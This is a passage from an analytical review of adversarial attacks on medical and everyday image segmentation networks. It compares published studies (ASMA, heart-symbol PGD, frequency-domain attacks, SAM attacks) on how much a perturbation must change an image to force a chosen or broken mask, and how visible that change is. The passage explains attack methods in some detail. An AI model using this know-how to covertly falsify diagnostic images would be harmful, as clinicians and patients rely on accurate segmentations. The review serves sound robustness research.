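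| Skin lesions | Adaptive mask | 4.11 ± 2.23 | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 89% ± 9% | 98% ± 1% |
| Skin lesions | Adaptive mask and growing step (ASMA) | 3.88 ± 1.99 | 0.16 ± 0.09 | 89% ± 10% | 98% ± 1% |

Most of the improvement came from the adaptive mask. On optic discs, it doubled the IoU and cut L2 by 39%. The growing step then raised IoU by three points and cut L2 by a further 12%. On skin lesions, the adaptive mask cut L2 by 65%, while the growing step cut it by another 6% and left the average IoU unchanged.

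The final attack shifts the trade-off curve, since it gets much closer to the target with about half the L2 on optic discs and a third of the L2 on skin lesions. The size of the shift is less certain. Ozbulak and colleagues compared ASMA only with simpler versions of their own attack. For each version, they reported the settings with the highest average IoU, but not how many steps the attack took. The static mask keeps changing the image after its results stop improving, so it might have reached an IoU of 47% with an L2 well below 4.60.

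They also did not report how much the target overlapped the network's mask before the attack. Masks from the same dataset may overlap considerably. For example, two equal circles whose centres are one radius apart have an IoU of 0.24. Such overlap can hardly explain a final average of 97%, but it could account for a good part of the static mask's 47%. It would also have made the task easier, since the attack does not need to change the labels of pixels in the overlap.

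### How visible the changes might be

Ozbulak and colleagues describe the modifications as "for the most part, invisible to the bare eye". They don't give the image size, so the table below is based on an assumed size of 256 × 256 pixels in colour, or 196,608 values per image. This size is consistent with their description of the change to the skin images as less than 1%.

| Final attack, average image | Optic discs | Skin lesions |
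|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2.47 | 3.88 |
| RMSE, 0 to 1 scale | 0.0056 | 0.0088 |
| RMSE in grey levels of 255 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| PSNR | 45 dB | 41 dB |
| L∞ in grey levels of 255 | 43 | 41 |

If the images were 512 × 512 pixels, the RMSE would be half as large and the PSNR 6 dB higher. L∞ does not depend on the image size.

The typical change is therefore one or two grey levels, but the largest is more than 40, or over five times the common noise limit of 8/255. L2 limits how many values can change this much. In an optic disc image with the average L2, at most 211 of the 196,608 values could change by 0.17. At most about 6,200 (3%) could change by more than 8/255, compared with about 15,300 (8%) for skin lesions. The real numbers may be much lower.

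"For the most part" is a fair description if changes below 8/255 are invisible, since at least 92% of the values in an average image stay within that limit. But people might notice the larger changes, especially if many of them lie close together. The averages don't show where these changes are, but many are probably in and around the areas that need a new label, because the adaptive mask takes its gradient only from those pixels.

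Some images changed much more than average. For skin lesions, one standard deviation above the mean is an L2 of 5.87 (a PSNR of about 38 dB) and an L∞ of 0.25 (about 64 grey levels).

A conference poster by Ozbulak and colleagues shows an altered eye photograph with an L2 of 2.3, an L∞ of 0.16 and an IoU of 98%. The perturbation appears beside it, multiplied by 100 to make it visible. The multiplied version shows where the photograph changed but is a poor guide to how much. On a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying by 100 pushes every change above 0.01 past the maximum, so a change of 3 grey levels could look the same as one of 41.

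The researchers did not test whether observers could see the perturbations, so the only evidence for invisibility is distances and a few example images. Later work on skin lesions does not fill this gap. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) reports single-step and PGD attacks on ISIC images at several noise limits, and notes that the perturbation is more noticeable at 0.5 than at 0.01. Those attacks did not aim at a chosen mask. They also tend to change a large share of the pixels by the full limit, whereas ASMA changes very few by as much as 0.16. An image from such an attack with a limit of 0.16 would therefore probably look much worse than an ASMA image with the same L∞.

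### A comparison with PGD on everyday photographs

Vo and colleagues extended ASMA from two classes to 21 and compared it with a targeted form of PGD. They attacked two versions of DeepLabV3, a network for segmenting everyday photographs. One was built on MobileNetV3, which is small enough for phones, and the other on the larger ResNet50. Their PGD limited the noise to 0.1 and followed the raw gradient instead of its sign. They used only a small batch of images.

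| Network and attack | IoU with the original mask | Pixel accuracy | Reported L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ASMA | 36.93% | 55.82% | 3,534,895.25 |
| ResNet50, PGD | 15.75% | 55.53% | 5,171.84 |
| MobileNetV3, ASMA | 42.31% | 58.85% | 7,650.44 |
| MobileNetV3, PGD | 14.88% | 53.39% | 5,020.88 |

The IoU here compares the network's output with the mask for the original image, so a lower score means that the attack moved the output further from that mask. It does not measure whether a targeted attack succeeded, because a perfect copy of the target and a meaningless scatter of pixels would both score 0 if neither overlapped the original mask. *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (2023), on attacks against a general-purpose segmentation network, uses the more informative comparison with the target mask.

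Vo and colleagues judged by eye how well the network's output matched the target. After PGD, the output contained recognisable shapes of an aeroplane and three people from the target images. After ASMA, the output visibly did not match the target mask, and they could also see slight differences between the altered photographs and the originals.

The L2 of 3.5 million is impossible for an ordinary photograph. Even on the 0 to 255 scale, it would take a colour image of about 8,000 × 8,000 pixels with every value changed from black to white or the reverse. The PGD figures are also impossible for an ordinary photograph, because an L2 of 5,172 requires at least 2.7 billion values if no value changes by more than 0.1.

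Vo and colleagues may have reported the sum of the squared changes without taking the square root. In that case, an image would need only about 517,000 values to produce the PGD figure, as many as a colour photograph of 415 × 415 pixels has. But ASMA's figure of 3.5 million would still be equivalent to changing every value in about seven such photographs from one end of the 0 to 1 scale to the other, so ASMA had probably pushed the values far outside the valid range. Ozbulak and colleagues required values to stay between 0 and 1, but Vo and colleagues omit this condition from their description of ASMA. For ResNet50, Vo and colleagues also set β ten times higher than the largest value in the original experiments, and τ a hundred times higher.

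The results are less extreme for MobileNetV3, where ASMA's reported L2 is 52% higher than PGD's (or 23% higher if the figures are sums of squares) and its output stays closer to the original mask. Vo and colleagues suggest that having many classes makes ASMA's perturbation sparse and weakens it. The formula does not support this, since each pixel not yet assigned its target class adds one term to the sum, whether there are 2 classes or 21. The choice of loss may matter more. PGD used cross-entropy, which depends on the target class's score relative to the others, while ASMA raises the target class's score without necessarily lowering the highest score.

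PGD seems to have worked better on these photographs, but the evidence is weak because the batch was small and the L2 values are unusable. The experiment also provides little evidence about medical images with two classes, where ASMA closely matched its targets.

### Attacks that needed less change

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Target attack on biomedical image segmentation model based on multi-scale gradients*, attacked U-Nets on the same two medical datasets. Their attack combines gradients from several scales, whereas most attacks use only the gradient of a loss on the network's final output. It also disturbs the network's internal features and uses a cross-entropy loss. They report a high IoU with the target and smaller perturbations, measured by L2 and L∞, than the best earlier method.

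In *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on eye images, Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023) describe the multi-scale attack as a combination of ASMA and feature perturbation that outperformed ASMA, but they give no figures. If its IoU was at least as high as ASMA's, the attack again improved the trade-off between IoU and distance, and the distances in the 2019 experiments were larger than necessary.

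Results on everyday photographs suggest that L∞ in particular could be far lower. Rony and colleagues designed an attack that explicitly minimises it. The attack gives each pixel a weight, which rises while the pixel lacks the wanted label and can fall once the pixel has it. The attack alternates between a gradient step that moves pixels towards their wanted labels and a step that shrinks the largest changes. An attack counts as successful when at least 99% of the pixels have the wanted label, close to ASMA's average pixel accuracy of 98% to 99%.

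Rony and colleagues ran targeted attacks on two image datasets. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the target was a mask with no objects. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the target was a smoothed map of the most common label at each position. The average L∞ was 0.26 and 0.34 grey levels for two standard networks on Pascal VOC, and 0.66 and 1.17 for two on Cityscapes. Attacks on a network trained to resist them needed 0.54 on Pascal VOC and 3.92 on Cityscapes.

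For the standard networks, these values are at least 35 times smaller than the 41 to 43 grey levels of ASMA. The average change (RMSE) can never exceed the maximum change (L∞), so it was at most 1.2 grey levels, compared with an estimated 1.4 and 2.2 for ASMA. However, the networks, images and targets were all different, and Rony and colleagues did not test ASMA.

They did test Dense Adversary Generation, an earlier attack that, like ASMA, adds up gradients from pixels that do not yet have the target label. With the larger of two step sizes, its average L∞ was 11 to 17 times that of the new attack on the same standard networks and targets. This makes it more plausible that ASMA's high peaks come from its search method and that its targets could be reached without them.

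Saving the images in an ordinary 8-bit format would remove the smallest of these perturbations. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does not produce valid digital images, because it allows fractions of a grey level. Rounding to 8 bits would restore every pixel that changed by less than half a grey level, so a perturbation with an L∞ of 0.34 would disappear completely. Any altered image in an 8-bit file has an L∞ of at least one grey level.

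## Experiments with a fixed limit on the change: chest X-rays

In 2021, Bortsova and colleagues made a network outline the heart in chest X-rays as a heart symbol. Unlike Ozbulak and colleagues, they fixed the noise limit in advance. They ran the attack at five limits, so their results show how the match with the target improves as the image changes more.

### The heart-symbol attack

The radiographs came from a Japanese dataset with reference outlines of the heart, both lungs and both clavicles. The originals are 2,048 × 2,048 pixels with a 12-bit intensity scale, and the researchers shrank them to 512 × 512 to speed up the calculations. They trained a network similar to a U-Net on 100 images and attacked it on 20 others. Before the attack, its heart outlines had an average IoU of 87.3% with the reference outlines.

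The target mask for each test image had a small or large heart symbol centred on the real heart. It also included the reference outlines of the lungs and clavicles, because an attack that targeted only the heart disrupted the segmentation of the structures around it. PGD then ran for 100 steps to raise the IoU with the target mask, averaged over the five structures.

The attack also relied on pixels outside the heart. In this network, each pixel's label depends on an area of 184 × 184 pixels around it. The perturbation worked as well as before when it was confined to the area that can influence the heart's labels, but the symbol lost its shape when the perturbation was confined to a box around the heart. Someone looking for the perturbation would therefore have to examine the surrounding tissue too.

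### Where extra noise stops helping

Bortsova and colleagues scaled the pixel values to between −1 and 1, so a limit of 0.04 is 2% of the intensity range, or about 5 grey levels out of 255. The table lists the conversions for all five limits and the white-box results.

| Noise limit (−1 to 1 scale) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the intensity range | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
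| Grey levels of 255 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| Small symbol: IoU with the target | 88.0% | 96.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Large symbol: IoU with the target | 66.7% | 83.2% | 95.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% |

The symbols partly overlapped the real heart. When the network's output matched the large symbol almost perfectly, its IoU with the reference heart was 41.8%, so the symbol and the real heart must overlap by about that much. The same reasoning gives about 34% for the small symbol. The output's IoU with each symbol therefore started well above zero, but most of the match still had to come from the attack.

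For the small symbol, doubling the limit from 0.01 to 0.02 (about 1% of the intensity range) adds 8.9 points of IoU, but three more doublings add only 1.7 points in total. The large symbol gains 16.5, 12.0, 3.5 and 0.4 points from the same four doublings, so raising the limit beyond about 4% of the range helps little. A study that tested only the highest limit would have changed pixels by up to 20 grey levels to draw the small symbol, when changes of up to 3 grey levels work almost as well.

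Bortsova and colleagues chose 0.04 for their later experiments because it was the smallest limit that gave excellent results for both symbols. At this limit, the network's outputs matched the symbols better than its normal outputs matched the real heart. For the small symbol, this was already true at 0.01.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested other medical imaging networks and found an even flatter curve. White-box attacks on convolutional networks succeeded 93.1% to 94.1% of the time at every limit from 2/255 to 32/255. The test counted successful attacks but did not score masks. Because the curve was already flat at the lowest limit, an even smaller change might have been enough.

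The researchers described the noise at 0.04 as "quite visually subtle", but they did not report L2, PSNR or SSIM. The PSNR would be at least 34 dB, its value if every pixel changed by the full 5.1 grey levels. The largest change is about one-eighth of that in the skin and eye images of Ozbulak and colleagues. But the average change could be larger because PGD pushes many pixels to the limit, so the X-rays may have more overall grain without strong peaks.

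The only evidence of how visible this grain is comes from the researchers' own inspection at default brightness and contrast. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training*, people identified most perturbed photographs at limits of 4/255 and above. This result may not carry over to X-rays, which have natural noise, but it is a reason not to assume that a perturbation limited to 5/255 is invisible.

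### Targets that the attack could not reach

In another experiment, Bortsova and colleagues tried to shrink or enlarge each structure, using a limit of 0.04. The table shows some of the results. The first column compares the network's normal output with the reference outline, and the others compare its output after the attack with the resized target.

| Structure | No attack | Size × 0.4 | Size × 0.8 | Size × 1.2 | Size × 1.8 |
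|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 87.3% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 95.1% |
| Left clavicle | 86.6% | 90.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 88.8% |
| Right clavicle | 87.0% | 92.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 88.1% |
| Left lung | 95.0% | 91.9% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 78.3% |
| Right lung | 95.4% | 95.5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 83.4% |

The attack was least effective when the target covered areas that look unlike the organ. A greatly enlarged lung extends into the air beside the body, the neck and the space between the lungs, and the network often did not label these areas as lung. Attacks that targeted the corners of the image also usually failed. The large heart symbol needed more noise for the same reason. Parts of it lay over the lungs, and at low limits the network sometimes labelled them as background.

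Relationships between organs also hindered the attack. When it shrank a clavicle, the network often extended the lung into the gap, which the target marked as background. This happened to some degree in most of the test images, yet the average IoU for structures meant to stay the same never fell below 98.9%. A high average can therefore hide an odd outline that a clinician might notice.

The heart's shape did not hinder the attack in the same way. The attack could replace it with a symbol that no patient's heart resembles, so the researchers concluded that the network had not really learned the shape. The failures apply only to this attack at this limit. More noise helped the large heart symbol extend into the lungs and might also have helped with the enlarged lungs.

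### Attacking without the network's weights

Bortsova and colleagues also designed perturbations on a substitute network and tried them on the target network. The two networks had the same architecture and shared 77 of their 100 training images, which favoured the attacker, but the attack failed at every limit.

| Noise limit | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small symbol: IoU with the target | 34.3% | 35.3% | 36.8% | 41.2% | 28.9% |
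| Small symbol: IoU with the real heart | 85.5% | 85.1% | 84.0% | 73.4% | 22.0% |
| Large symbol: IoU with the target | 43.3% | 43.2% | 43.4% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| Large symbol: IoU with the real heart | 85.8% | 85.2% | 84.8% | 77.8% | 26.0% |

With limits up to 0.04, the network still outlined an ordinary heart. At 0.16, the outline broke up but came no closer to the symbol, so the attack worked only as a crude untargeted one.

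The researchers suspected that the difference in training data was the cause. A targeted perturbation has to push many pixels towards particular labels, and the directions that do this in one network may not work in another. They tried only plain PGD, and suggested that methods that vary the image during the attack might transfer better.

The untargeted attack transferred a little better, but it needed far more noise than in the white-box setting. With full access to the network, a limit of 0.02 brought the average IoU with the reference outlines almost to zero. With the substitute network, the IoU was still 84.2% at that limit and 12.7% at 0.16, eight times the limit.

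Later work on three-dimensional scans found a similar gap between networks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024), an untargeted PGD attack with a limit of 8/255 cut a U-Net's Dice score from 85.5% to 21.4%. The same images lowered the scores of five other networks by only 1.6 to 3.1 points, although a frequency-based attack transferred better.

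### Does a targeted attack need a larger change?

Bortsova and colleagues reported that the targeted attack did not need more noise than the untargeted one, even though it had to produce one particular mask. At a limit of 0.02, the untargeted attack reduced the IoU with the reference outlines to almost zero, and they judged that the targeted attack already fitted both symbols.

This description fits the small symbol, which reached 96.9%. The large one reached only 83.2% at 0.02 and needed 0.04 to pass 95%. The tasks also differed, since the untargeted attack disrupted all five structures and the targeted one changed the heart while preserving the rest. Because each limit was double the one before, the experiment could miss a difference of less than a factor of two.

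An earlier study found that targeting did cost more. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, attacked a network that segments street scenes. They wanted to optimise IoU directly, but a tiny change to an image usually leaves every label as it was, so IoU gives no gradient to follow. Their solution was a smooth loss:

loss = P( g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ ) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

ŷ is the network's current mask, y is the mask it is compared with, g is the network's score for a mask, and ℓ is the error the attacker cares about, such as one based on IoU. P is the probability that the score for y minus the score for ŷ is smaller than a random number γ from a standard normal distribution. This probability changes smoothly with the scores, so it provides a gradient. When the network scores its current mask much higher than y, the probability is close to 1 and the loss is close to ℓ.

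The table compares this loss with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), a standard training loss. "Halfway" means performance, measured by IoU, had dropped by 50%. "End" means the attack had converged or reached 300 steps. The perceptibility score is the root-mean-square pixel change (RMSE) and does not involve any observers.

| Attack | SSIM, halfway | SSIM, end | Perceptibility, halfway | Perceptibility, end |
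|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, NLL | 0.9989 | 0.9950 | 0.0037 | 0.0117 |
| Untargeted, Houdini | 0.9995 | 0.9959 | 0.0026 | 0.0095 |
| Targeted, NLL | 0.9972 | 0.9935 | 0.0074 | 0.0389 |
| Targeted, Houdini | 0.9975 | 0.9937 | 0.0054 | 0.0392 |

With the Houdini loss, the targeted attack changed the image about twice as much as the untargeted attack at the halfway point and about four times as much at the end. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the final change averaged about 10 grey levels for the targeted attack and 2.4 for the untargeted one. SSIM was also higher for the untargeted attack, but every score was above 0.99.

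These ratios are rough, because the table does not show how closely the final outputs matched their targets. A targeted attack that kept changing the image for all 300 steps could have a high final score even if a smaller change would have been enough. The extra change needed for a targeted attack also varied with the task. When Cisse and colleagues attacked a network that locates people's joints in photographs, the targeted Houdini attack needed only 1.3 times as much change at the halfway point. They called the altered street scenes indistinguishable from the originals, but the only perception test they ran was on audio recordings.

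Rony and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much targeting increases the change an attack needs, because their attack searches for the smallest L∞ both with and without a target. They published two untargeted examples in which changes of at most 0.67 and 0.53 grey levels gave more than 99% of the pixels a wrong label. The table gives the median over all images, in grey levels out of 255.

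| Images and network | Untargeted | Targeted | Targeted ÷ untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, DeepLabV3+ | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Pascal VOC, HRNet | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| Pascal VOC, network trained to resist attacks | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.7 |
| Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ | 0.24 | 1.15 | 4.8 |
| Cityscapes, SegFormer | 0.33 | 0.65 | 2.0 |
| Cityscapes, network trained to resist attacks | 0.81 | 3.64 | 4.5 |

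Targeted attacks needed smaller perturbations than untargeted attacks on the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC but larger ones on the street scenes of Cityscapes, probably because the tasks differed. The Pascal VOC target was plain background, which is already the most common label, so the targeted attack mainly had to erase objects, while the untargeted attack had to make the network predict objects almost everywhere. On Cityscapes, the untargeted attack could give each pixel whichever wrong label was easiest to reach, while the targeted attack had to produce a specific street layout.

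Medical images with two classes are closer to Pascal VOC in that background usually dominates, so a target that erases or resizes a lesion leaves most labels unchanged. With only two classes, each pixel has just one wrong label, so making every pixel wrong is the same as targeting the inverted mask. A modest targeted change might well need less noise than inverting the whole mask. An untargeted attack that only has to make the network miss the lesion would need an amount of noise much closer to that of the targeted change.

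The choice of attack method can reverse the comparison between targeted and untargeted attacks. Rony and colleagues also ran PGD with a standard cross-entropy loss and searched for the lowest limit that worked. On Cityscapes with DeepLabV3+, the targeted version needed a median of 3.49 grey levels, while the untargeted version failed on more than half of the images at any limit. This attack alone would suggest that targeting is much easier, but the better attack shows the opposite. The X-ray comparison used only PGD, with a different loss, so it may partly reflect how well PGD suits each task.

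### Brain tumours on MRI

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation*, allowed changes of up to 5% of the image's maximum intensity, or about 13 grey levels of 255, which is more than the heart-symbol study needed. They attacked a three-dimensional U-Net that marks parts of brain tumours in MRI scans. They used scans from 283 patients and kept a fifth of the data for testing.

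The experiments compared three attacks, which were a single gradient-sign step, an iterative version with ten steps, and a targeted iterative version. The targeted attack tried to make the network label every pixel as dead or non-enhancing tumour, a segmentation no real brain scan would produce. Dice measures the overlap between the network's output and the true mask, so a lower score means more damage.

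| Attack | Dice, tumour core | Dice, enhancing tumour | Dice, whole tumour | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.821 | 0.668 | 0.748 | – | – |
| Single step | 0.561 | 0.370 | 0.549 | 27.7 dB | 0.646 |
| Iterative | 0.342 | 0.230 | 0.393 | 27.9 dB | 0.470 |
| Iterative, targeted | 0.461 | 0.365 | 0.486 | 29.5 dB | 0.735 |

The targeted attack changed the images least and did less damage than the untargeted iterative attack. We can learn little from this about how much an image must change to produce a chosen output, because Liu and colleagues did not measure how well the output matched the target. The text says that the attack minimises the loss between the output and the target, but the published formula adds the gradient of this loss, which would move the output away from the target. If the code used the same sign, the attack was not a targeted one.

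The single-step and iterative attacks have almost the same PSNR, but their SSIM scores are 0.646 and 0.470 respectively. Liu and colleagues described the effects as barely discernible, which is hard to reconcile with such low SSIM scores. The scores may be low because small changes in the dark background of brain scans reduce SSIM sharply. Alternatively, the researchers, who ran no observer study, may have underestimated how visible the changes were.

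The final targeted Houdini images of street scenes had a perceptibility score of 0.039 and an SSIM of about 0.994. The single-step brain images had a similar RMSE of 0.041 but an SSIM of 0.646. The intensity scales may differ, as do the images and noise patterns. An SSIM that seems reassuring for one kind of image therefore can't serve as a standard for another.

### Models that respond to prompts

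More recent attacks often aim at promptable models, which segment whatever a user indicates with a click, a box or a phrase. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* adapted CLIPSeg, which takes text prompts, to medical images and then tested it against untargeted white-box attacks. The table shows the Dice scores under 40-step PGD.

| Noise limit | No attack | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
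|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 88.8% | 71.3% | 79.2% | 47.8% | 37.7% |
| Skin lesions | 92.3% | 89.3% | 90.4% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Heart ultrasound | 89.9% | 46.6% | 34.2% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

On endoscopy and skin images, the attack did less damage at 0.03 than at 0.01. A limit of 0.03 allows every perturbation that 0.01 allows, so the attack must have missed stronger perturbations at 0.03, perhaps because its steps were badly sized. On skin images, it was also weaker at every limit than a single gradient-sign step, which cut Dice to 84.4% at 0.01. These results therefore overstate how much noise an attacker needs.

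On heart ultrasound, the curve looks more like the one for X-rays. Dice falls steeply at first, but raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers it by less than one point. Changes within the lowest limit cut Dice almost in half. That limit was about 2.6 grey levels if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

Attacks on the Segment Anything (SAM) family usually allow changes of up to 8 to 10 grey levels on a 0–255 scale. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) used a limit of 10 for attacks on models derived from SAM, including one that segments organs on abdominal CT. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attacked SAM2, which also tracks objects through video. It used a limit of 10 for a single perturbation that works on many images and 8 for perturbations made for a single image.

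In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked SAM3 and two variants with a limit of 10/255. One fixed perturbation cut the average IoU on videos with text prompts from 70.2% to 4.6%. They also tested limits from 2/255 to 32/255 on SAM3 and found a strong effect at 4/255, so their main experiments may have used more noise than necessary.

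The attacks on SAM2 and SAM3 make objects disappear from the output, which is closer to the plain-background target on Pascal VOC than to a heart symbol. They use videos of everyday scenes, not medical ones. *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* instead aims at a chosen shape, taken from the mask of a second image. Zhou and colleagues point out in their SAM3 paper that this method attacks only the image encoder, so it does not depend on a particular prompt.

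Raising the limit did not always make an attack that worked on one model work on another. At 10/255, an older attack called DarkSAM reduced SAM's performance by 98% but SAM2's by only 22%. In the paper on the 2025 attack, SAM2 still segmented objects fairly well at 32/255 when a DarkSAM perturbation designed on the first frame of a video was added to all the later frames.

The main experiments in the papers on SAM2 and SAM3 use noise limits at least twice the 4/255 at which people began to identify most perturbed photographs. Both papers still describe adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, and the one on SAM3 explicitly relies on the noise limit to keep them so.

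## Experiments that build perceptual similarity into the attack: CT and MRI volumes

Hanif, Naseer and colleagues (2023) attacked networks that segment whole CT and MRI scans in *Frequency Domain Adversarial Training for Robust Volumetric Medical Segmentation*. Their attack lowers the overlap with the correct mask while also optimising similarity to the original scan. The results show how much damage is possible at each level of perceptual similarity, and when further change to the scan stops adding to that damage. Because the attack is untargeted, they can't show how much a scan must change before a network outputs a chosen outline. The researchers also tested random noise, which helps to separate how visible a perturbation is from how harmful it is.

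### How the frequency attack works

PGD changes each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) directly. The frequency attack instead changes the strength of the wave patterns that make up the scan, and repeats these steps:

1. Cut the volume into cubic blocks, for example of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform to each block. This rewrites the block as a sum of patterns, from uniform brightness to fine detail, and gives each pattern a coefficient for its strength.
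3. Divide each coefficient by a whole number q, round the result and multiply it by q again.
4. Transform the coefficients back into voxels and join the blocks.
5. Use the gradient to raise or lower each q by 1, keeping it between 1 and a chosen limit.

If q is 20, a coefficient of 37 becomes 40, because 37/20 is 1.85 and rounds to 2. A coefficient of 9 becomes 0, so its pattern disappears from the block. JPEG compression discards detail in much the same way, but it uses a fixed table of divisors, whereas the attack adjusts a separate table for each block to do as much damage as possible.

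The coarsening limit, which is the largest q allowed, replaces the noise limit. Rounding moves a coefficient by at most half of q, so with the usual scaling of the transform, which preserves L2, the RMSE can't exceed half the coarsening limit. For a limit of 20 on the 0 to 255 scale, the RMSE is at most 10 grey levels, and probably much lower because many coefficients are already close to zero. A single voxel can change by more than 10, since changes to many patterns can add up at one point.

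The attack searches for the values of q that solve

maximise L_Dice(network's mask for x′, correct mask) − L_SSIM(x, x′)

Here x is the original scan and x′ the altered one. L_Dice grows as the overlap with the correct mask shrinks, and L_SSIM is 1 minus the average SSIM. The two terms have equal weight. A change to the scan that adds 0.05 to L_Dice improves the objective by 0.03 if it lowers SSIM by 0.02, but makes the objective worse if it lowers SSIM by 0.08. The SSIM term therefore discourages visible changes to structure but doesn't guarantee any minimum similarity.

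A high SSIM after such an attack would be weak evidence that the change is invisible, because the search favours changes that SSIM is least sensitive to. Hanif and colleagues instead reported LPIPS as a similarity, where higher scores mean the images are more alike, so their score of 98.70 probably corresponds to an LPIPS distance of 0.013. They didn't name the network used to compute the score or explain how they applied a measure designed for colour photographs to grey volumes.

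### Damage at each level of similarity

The main tests used 12 abdominal CT scans from a dataset called Synapse. The target was UNETR, a network that combines convolutional layers with a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of a scan to each other. Dice is the average over 13 organs and the background. These results are for blocks of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels:

| Coarsening limit | Dice | LPIPS similarity |
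|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.31% | – |
| 10 | 65.95% | 99.10 |
| 20 | 56.24% | 98.70 |
| 30 | 50.96% | 98.33 |
| 40 | 49.58% | 97.90 |
| 60 | 48.83% | 96.60 |
| 80 | 48.76% | 94.50 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 40 cuts Dice by 16.4 points and similarity by 1.2. Raising it from 40 to 80 cuts Dice by only another 0.8 points but similarity by another 3.4, so the scan looks less like the original while the segmentation hardly gets worse.

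The published procedure doesn't fully explain the results for q limits above 20. Each q starts at 1 and changes by 1 per step, so it can't pass 20 in the standard run of 20 steps, and higher limits should make no difference. The researchers presumably used more steps or larger ones. If so, some of the extra damage may come from a more thorough search. Even with the limit kept at 20, going from 20 steps to 60 lowered Dice from 56.24% to 52.25%, while similarity fell only from 98.70 to 98.52.

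Block size had a larger effect. With the limit at 20 and 20 steps, the results were:

| Block edge, in voxels | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 63.48% | 56.24% | 41.30% | 32.40% | 28.19% | 28.08% |
| LPIPS similarity | 98.90 | 98.70 | 98.14 | 97.49 | 97.16 | 96.47 |

Blocks of 32 voxels bring Dice down to 32.40% at a similarity of 97.49. With blocks of 8, even a limit of 60 leaves Dice at 48.83%, at a lower similarity of 96.60. Larger blocks therefore give the attacker a better trade-off between lowering Dice and preserving similarity, at least up to 48 voxels. Hanif and colleagues don't say why. One possibility is that larger blocks include patterns that change the brightness gradually over a wide area.

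Hanif and colleagues found that the SSIM term makes the attacked scan more similar to the original, as measured by LPIPS, but slightly weakens the attack, leaving a higher Dice. In a comparison with other attacks, they listed their standard settings without the term and reported a Dice of 52.54% and an LPIPS similarity of 97.84. The same settings with the term gave 56.24% and 98.70. If the term accounts for the whole difference, it raised Dice by 3.7 points and reduced the LPIPS distance by 40%.

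The attacker can recover that loss by coarsening more. With the SSIM term and a limit of 30, Dice was 50.96% and similarity was 98.33, both better for the attacker than in the version apparently without the term. So the term seems to improve the trade-off between lowering Dice and preserving similarity, at least when LPIPS measures the change.

### Pixel attacks and random noise

Hanif and colleagues also compared the frequency attack, now using blocks of 32 voxels, with pixel attacks and random Gaussian noise. They tested the attacks and noise on UNETR and a later network, UNETR++. The pixel limits and the standard deviations of the noise are in grey levels out of 255.

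| Change to the scan | UNETR: Dice | UNETR: similarity | UNETR++: Dice | UNETR++: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | – | 84.7% | – |
| Single gradient-sign step, limit 4 | 62.8% | 98.8 | 73.1% | 94.7 |
| PGD, limit 4 | 62.7% | 98.9 | 77.5% | 95.7 |
| PGD, limit 8 | 50.8% | 95.3 | 67.1% | 85.1 |
| Frequency attack, limit 20 | 32.2% | 97.5 | 45.3% | 94.2 |
| Frequency attack, limit 30 | 29.8% | 96.9 | 39.3% | 94.7 |
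| Random noise, standard deviation 4 | 74.2% | 97.7 | 84.7% | 93.3 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 8 | 73.9% | 91.1 | 84.3% | 78.2 |

On both networks, the frequency attack did more damage than PGD with a limit of 8 while keeping a higher similarity. Its advantage is less clear for weaker attacks. PGD with a limit of 4 reduced UNETR's Dice to 62.67% at a similarity of 98.94. Linear interpolation between the frequency attack's results for limits of 10 and 20 with the smaller blocks gives almost the same Dice at that similarity, so the two attacks were about equally damaging there.

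The pixel attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been. On UNETR++, a single step with a limit of 4 grey levels did more damage than PGD, although PGD could in principle have found the same perturbation. Hanif and colleagues ran PGD with steps of 3 grey levels within a limit of 4, which is a crude search.

On UNETR, random noise with a standard deviation of 4 had a lower similarity score than PGD with a limit of 4 (97.71 against 98.94), meaning the noise was rated more visible. Yet it left Dice at 74.19%, almost the same as the 74.31% for unaltered scans, while PGD cut it by more than 11 points. The noise was slightly larger, with an RMSE of 4 and some higher peaks, whereas PGD changes no voxel by more than 4. But size doesn't explain the difference in damage, since noise twice as strong lowered similarity to 91.1 and still reduced Dice by only 0.4 points. The similarity score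 therefore doesn't indicate whether a perturbation will mislead the network.

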